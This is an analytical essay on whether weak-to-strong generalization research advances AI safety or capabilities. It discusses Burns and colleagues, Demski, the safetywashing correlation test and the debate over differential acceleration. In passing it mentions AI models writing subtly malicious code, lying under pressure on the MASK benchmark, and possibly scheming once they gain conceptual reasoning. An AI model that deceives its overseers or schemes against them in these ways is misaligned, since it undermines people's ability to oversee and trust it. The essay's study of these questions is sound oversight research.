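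Sun and colleagues had a more ambitious goal. They gave the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics as examples of hard problems without known solutions. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that no person had proved.

AI systems can produce results that no human has published. Such results do not show that weak labels can train a model to that level, because a program can check exactly whether a formal proof is correct, however hard the proof was to find. Weak supervision is meant for tasks where no such check exists, such as judging whether a model has described its own work honestly.

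## How researchers classify the work and why they disagree

Researchers have presented closely related weak-to-strong methods both as ways to oversee superhuman AI and as ways to train models in mathematics more cheaply. They disagree about whether this is safety research or capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more capable. This is partly because they use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for different things, and partly because they make different guesses about how much a safety researcher's discovery would speed up AI companies.

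### What the name refers to

In a 2025 exchange on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, researchers discussed whether weak-to-strong generalization is a technique. Drawing on the 2023 analogy with people supervising superhuman systems, one participant described it as a model of the oversight problem, much as a wind tunnel is a model of flight, that researchers use to develop methods. Many people call it a method itself, which seemed to this participant like a category mistake.

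Burns and colleagues use the term both ways. They say researchers can use their setup to compare oversight methods, but in an appendix they list "weak-to-strong generalization techniques" beside RLHF as a way to align a model.

According to a reply in the exchange, weak-to-strong generalization is a research area that studies how a stronger student learns what a weaker teacher is trying to demonstrate. The term also refers to the phenomenon that occurs when this works. It would become an alignment technique only once someone specified how people would give the demonstrations and how the student would use them. The reply added that people should eventually replace the weak teacher, even if a trusted weaker model helps by generating data.

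The classification depends on whether "weak-to-strong generalization" refers to the phenomenon, a technique or the research area. The phenomenon is a fact about how neural networks learn, like overfitting, and belongs to neither category. A technique such as the confidence loss works with labels for almost any task. Only the research area has an aim, and two groups can run nearly identical experiments with different aims.

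### The case for calling it safety research

Burns and colleagues see usefulness with current models as a sign of real progress, but not as the goal. They write that it is "certainly not sufficient" for aligning superintelligence, and that alignment researchers often pursue it at the expense of realism. They would judge an experiment by how closely it resembles the future problem, and a method by whether it relies on assumptions that will fail for superhuman models. This is one reason they preferred fine-tuning to prompting. Their intuition is that prompting pushes a model toward predicting human text, while fine-tuning pushes it toward outputting its latent knowledge.

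By this standard, much of the later work on reasoning is weak as safety research, because most of it used correct answers at some point. But the standard depends on forecasts about future models, so two people who disagree about how easily those models will imitate their supervisors could also disagree about whether a method qualifies.

Demski introduces weak-to-strong generalization as an approach to "alignment (and capabilities)" and concedes that it could be seen as only capabilities work. Demski still considers it relevant to alignment because it matters most where strong feedback, such as accurate labels, is missing, and such feedback is clearly missing for human values. Nobody can write down everything that people value, but people can write down simplified models of it. One example Demski gives is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which health economists use to compare treatments.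 A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poor health counts as less. An AI system would lose real information about human welfare if it ignored QALYs, but it would go badly wrong if it took them as the whole truth. Weak labels raise the same problem of how to learn from a source that is only roughly right.

Demski does not claim that solving weak-to-strong generalization would solve alignment, except in the extreme case where the solution always generalized correctly in practice. Such a solution would also provide superintelligence.

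Other subjects besides values also lack strong feedback. Business plans and essays, for example, have no reliable labels, and companies would pay for a model that could judge them. Demski's criterion gives a reason to care about weak supervision on tasks that are hard to check, but some of those tasks are commercial.

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its April 2026 study partly because better methods might help it build better automated alignment researchers. The agents in the study had a clear score to raise, PGR, but many alignment problems have no such score. If the agents found methods that worked across subjects, Anthropic could use those methods to train agents to evaluate progress on "fuzzier" tasks, such as scoping a research project. Anthropic says alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves such tasks.

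That contrast seems overstated. A company choosing between new model architectures also has to scope projects and judge ideas before seeing results. Agents that did this work better would speed up both kinds of research. Alignment would gain more only if it depends more on such judgements, which is plausible, but the April study did not test this.

The argument from competitiveness is that commercial usefulness is itself a safety advantage. Developers are unlikely to adopt a safety method that is expensive or makes their models much less useful. A company that had paid for a superhuman model would have little reason to train it to imitate human judgement. A safety method therefore has to bring out the model's full ability for developers to adopt it.

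This argument explains why a safety method should preserve capability, but it doesn't show that every method that does so is safe. Suppose two methods raise a model's score on ordinary tasks from 70% to 90%, but only one also makes the model report its own mistakes. A company that looked only at those scores would have no reason to prefer the method that improves reporting. The argument also weakens the case for safety researchers doing the work, because companies would develop a profitable method anyway.

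Demski contacted one of the 2023 researchers, whose reason for not working on weak-to-strong generalization was that it sometimes fails.

### Why others see capabilities research

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, sets a stricter rule in *AI Safety Research*, an overview of its projects. The center does not pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's underlying general capabilities.

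The word "underlying" makes this rule hard to apply to elicitation. If weak labels only bring out what a model can already do, its underlying capabilities have not changed, and the rule seems to allow the work. But a student model that rises from 60% to 75% on maths is a more capable product, even if it had the ability before training. If the rule covers what users can get from the model, much weak-to-strong research would break it.

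*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the same center, argues that researchers often present capability improvements as safety progress. It attributes this partly to "safety by association", the assumption that work is about safety because a safety team produced it. OpenAI's 2023 paper came from its Superalignment team. In it, Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong learning as a special type of weakly supervised learning, an older field that trains models on unreliable labels. They say that their setting differs because the student is much more capable than its teacher and the teacher's errors are harder to deal with than random noise. Both differences matter for oversight, but they also matter to a company that wants to train a strong model with poor labels.

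Ren and colleagues also present the argument that scalable oversight is "late-stage capabilities" work. Developers now improve their models partly with human labels. Once models are good enough, ordinary labels will no longer help, and developers will need better supervision to keep improving them. On this view, oversight research removes an obstacle to building superhuman AI. The opposing argument is that without such research, nobody could tell whether a superhuman system was writing subtly malicious code.

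Both arguments can be correct, since the same lack of good supervision can hold back progress and make a finished system dangerous. Ren and colleagues list both under the heading "dubious intuitive arguments". They think verbal reasoning is a poor guide to what counts as safety research, and propose a measurement instead.

### The correlation test

Ren and colleagues ask whether models that are more capable in general also score higher on a safety benchmark. Their test has three steps.

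1. Run many models on ordinary capability benchmarks. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, on subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and medicine.
2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale and use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. A model's value on this combination is its capabilities score. For the chat models, it captured 70.8% of the variation across the benchmarks.
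3. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score means safer, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.

They use Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. When no models tie, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [n × (n² − 1)]

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

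| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

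Researchers have used QuALITY and GPQA in scalable oversight experiments. Ren and colleagues conclude that both are capability benchmarks, and that many methods developed with them are repackaged ways to answer more questions correctly. Wen and colleagues tested Internal Coherence Maximization on TruthfulQA, among other tasks, so the same criticism would apply to that result. More capable models did worse on the last two benchmarks in the table, which suggests that general progress will not fix those problems. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems like these, which are likely to persist as models improve.

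### Applying the test to PGR

Ren and colleagues did not test PGR. Their method compares models, whereas PGR measures how well a training method works with a particular supervisor and student. The closest equivalent to their test would be to train many students with the same supervisor and method, then compare each student's PGR with its capabilities score.

PGR already corrects for some of the difference in capability, because it measures each student against its own ceiling. Suppose a supervisor gets 60% of questions right. A small student reaches 66% with a ceiling of 70%, and a large one reaches 81% with a ceiling of 95%. Both have a PGR of 0.6, although the larger student is 15 percentage points more accurate.

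In the 2023 experiments, PGR rose with student size on the language tasks and fell with student size in chess. The test would therefore probably find a positive correlation on language and a negative one on chess, but the negative correlation would not make chess a safety subject. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

Their results on calibration suggest, by analogy, that PGR is most informative when researchers compare methods on the same pair of models. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also depends on how accurate the model is. Across language models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score may still be a good way to compare calibration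 methods on a single model.

Researchers may not keep holding the models constant. Ren and colleagues report that researchers have often dropped similar norms once a benchmark became popular, because using a more capable model is an easy way to improve the score. Even with the models held constant, researchers cannot isolate a safety component of PGR as they can isolate the calibration component of the Brier score, because PGR measures accuracy on whatever task they chose.

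A more useful test would keep the two models fixed and vary the training method. It would measure each method's PGR on a safety target, such as honest reports about the model's own work, and on an ordinary skill, such as writing programs. If the methods ranked in the same order on both, the research would be dual-use. If some methods helped much more with honesty than with programming, they would be what Ren and colleagues call differential safety progress. Rankings may differ between subjects, since one of the two methods in the April 2026 transfer tests helped with maths but made code worse. However, neither maths nor code was a safety target.

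Any correlation across current models could also change in later ones. If more capable models copy their supervisors more easily, as Burns and colleagues expect, a property that has improved with capability so far could get worse. Ren and colleagues similarly say that if rare alignment failures persist in more capable models, as some people argue, current benchmarks do not capture them. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that a benchmark measures capability, but weaker evidence that the underlying problem will disappear.

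### Whether safety gains can outpace capability gains

Some safety researchers accept that their work will make AI systems more capable but argue that it will help safety more. They want to speed up the development of the skills that safety research needs, a strategy known as differential acceleration. Weak-to-strong methods could contribute, because many of those skills involve judgements that nobody can easily check.

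Opponents reply that AI companies can reuse an elicitation technique for any skill. If a method teaches a model to judge safety arguments from imperfect labels, a company can replace the labels with ones about chip design. Telling models to think step by step, for example, looked like a harmless way to elicit better answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models. Opponents also doubt that safety research needs different skills from capabilities research, since AI agents are bad at both partly because they have poor judgement on tasks with no known correct answers to check against.

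Defenders of the strategy distinguish datasets from techniques. Someone who collected training data in Ainu, an endangered language of Japan, could make a model much better at Ainu without making it much better at ethics or mathematics. Recordings of philosophers at work might improve a model's philosophy with little effect on its engineering. But some defenders concede that general training techniques tend to improve many abilities at once. The distinction therefore supports their case for a set of weak labels about honesty, but not for a weak-to-strong method, which can use labels about anything.

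A better defence of the methods is that companies already have a superior one, reinforcement learning, for tasks where a program can check the answers. Weak labels should make the most difference where a program can't, which is also where Demski thinks they matter for alignment. But this is only a matter of degree, since in experiments by Park and colleagues, guidance from a weak teacher improved reinforcement learning even when a program checked every answer.

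Another common reply is that companies already spend so much on general capabilities that safety researchers add little. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes this. It quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, who expects incidental capability progress from safety research to be "a small part of total progress". It responds that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, when people with the relevant information work to make them so. A useful idea may therefore go unused for some time, even in a well-funded industry.

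Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, makes a related point about public discussion. Some questions have so many connected parts that people could plausibly approach them in many ways, so it is risky to assume that capabilities researchers have already had every useful idea. Cameron D. does not know what, if anything, follows from this in practice.

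There is no clear evidence that any released model relies on weak-to-strong training, which favours the view that the effect is small. But the lack of evidence may only reflect how unreliable the methods have been. A method that worked consistently would be better for safety and would also spread faster.

The replies combine three claims that are in some tension: a small safety team can easily improve a neglected skill, that skill overlaps with general capability, and companies have already made all the easy general gains. All three can be true only if the overlap is small. A safety team could test that by checking whether its trained model also improved on ordinary benchmarks.

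williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, raises a danger that does not depend on companies copying anything. Conceptual reasoning is roughly the philosophical kind, for problems that no experiment or proof can settle. Its supporters "expect conceptual reasoning to accelerate AI safety more than it accelerates scheming", and williawa expects the opposite. In williawa's view, today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and their weakness at this kind of reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming. If so, eliciting the skill could be harmful even inside a safety project. The plan that Burns and colleagues set out avoids this problem only if base models have no long-term goals, which is one of its stated assumptions.

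It is also hard to tell whether a piece of research helps safety more than capabilities. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* points out that most of the ways research might advance alignment have not happened yet. People can therefore argue either way, and they have a motive to decide that their own work is beneficial.

One objection, raised in the note itself, is that some safety research takes a fixed amount of time. In the note's example, alignment requires 1,000 person-years of work. Many people could share 900 of those years in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years from start to finish. If a discovery made the shared work much faster but brought superhuman AI forward from 30 years away to 20, none of the four long projects would finish in time, even though the discovery saved more work in alignment than in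 capabilities. The numbers are illustrative, and the objection has little force if alignment has no such long projects or if AI agents could shorten them.

### Finding flaws and writing code

The classification can depend on the ability being elicited, even if the models and the training method stay the same. Using weak labels to teach a student to write better programs yields a better commercial product, while using them to teach it to find hidden flaws in another AI system's programs gives people a way to check work they cannot follow, as Burns and colleagues hoped.

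But checking code well also helps with writing it. Suppose a model writes correct programs 40% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct programs and 10% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 programs, it accepts 36 correct and 6 faulty ones, so about 86% of the accepted programs are correct. A company could get this improvement without retraining the model that writes the code, or it could use the checker as a reward model to train one that writes better code. The code task in the April 2026 study was to judge whether a program was correct, which is closer to this commercial use than to catching deliberate sabotage.

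Attackers could also use a flaw detector. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tend to have more knowledge that would be useful in a cyberattack. Whether eliciting the ability to detect flaws improves safety, and by how much, therefore depends partly on who has access to it and whether they use it to repair flaws or exploit them.

Honesty is easier to separate from general capability if researchers measure it properly. The honesty target in the 2023 plan, judging whether a statement is true, mostly tests accuracy. MASK, a 2025 benchmark that the Center for AI Safety lists among its projects, tests honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure despite high scores on truthfulness tests. If weak labels made a student more honest on such a test without making it more accurate, the result would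 satisfy the center's rule.
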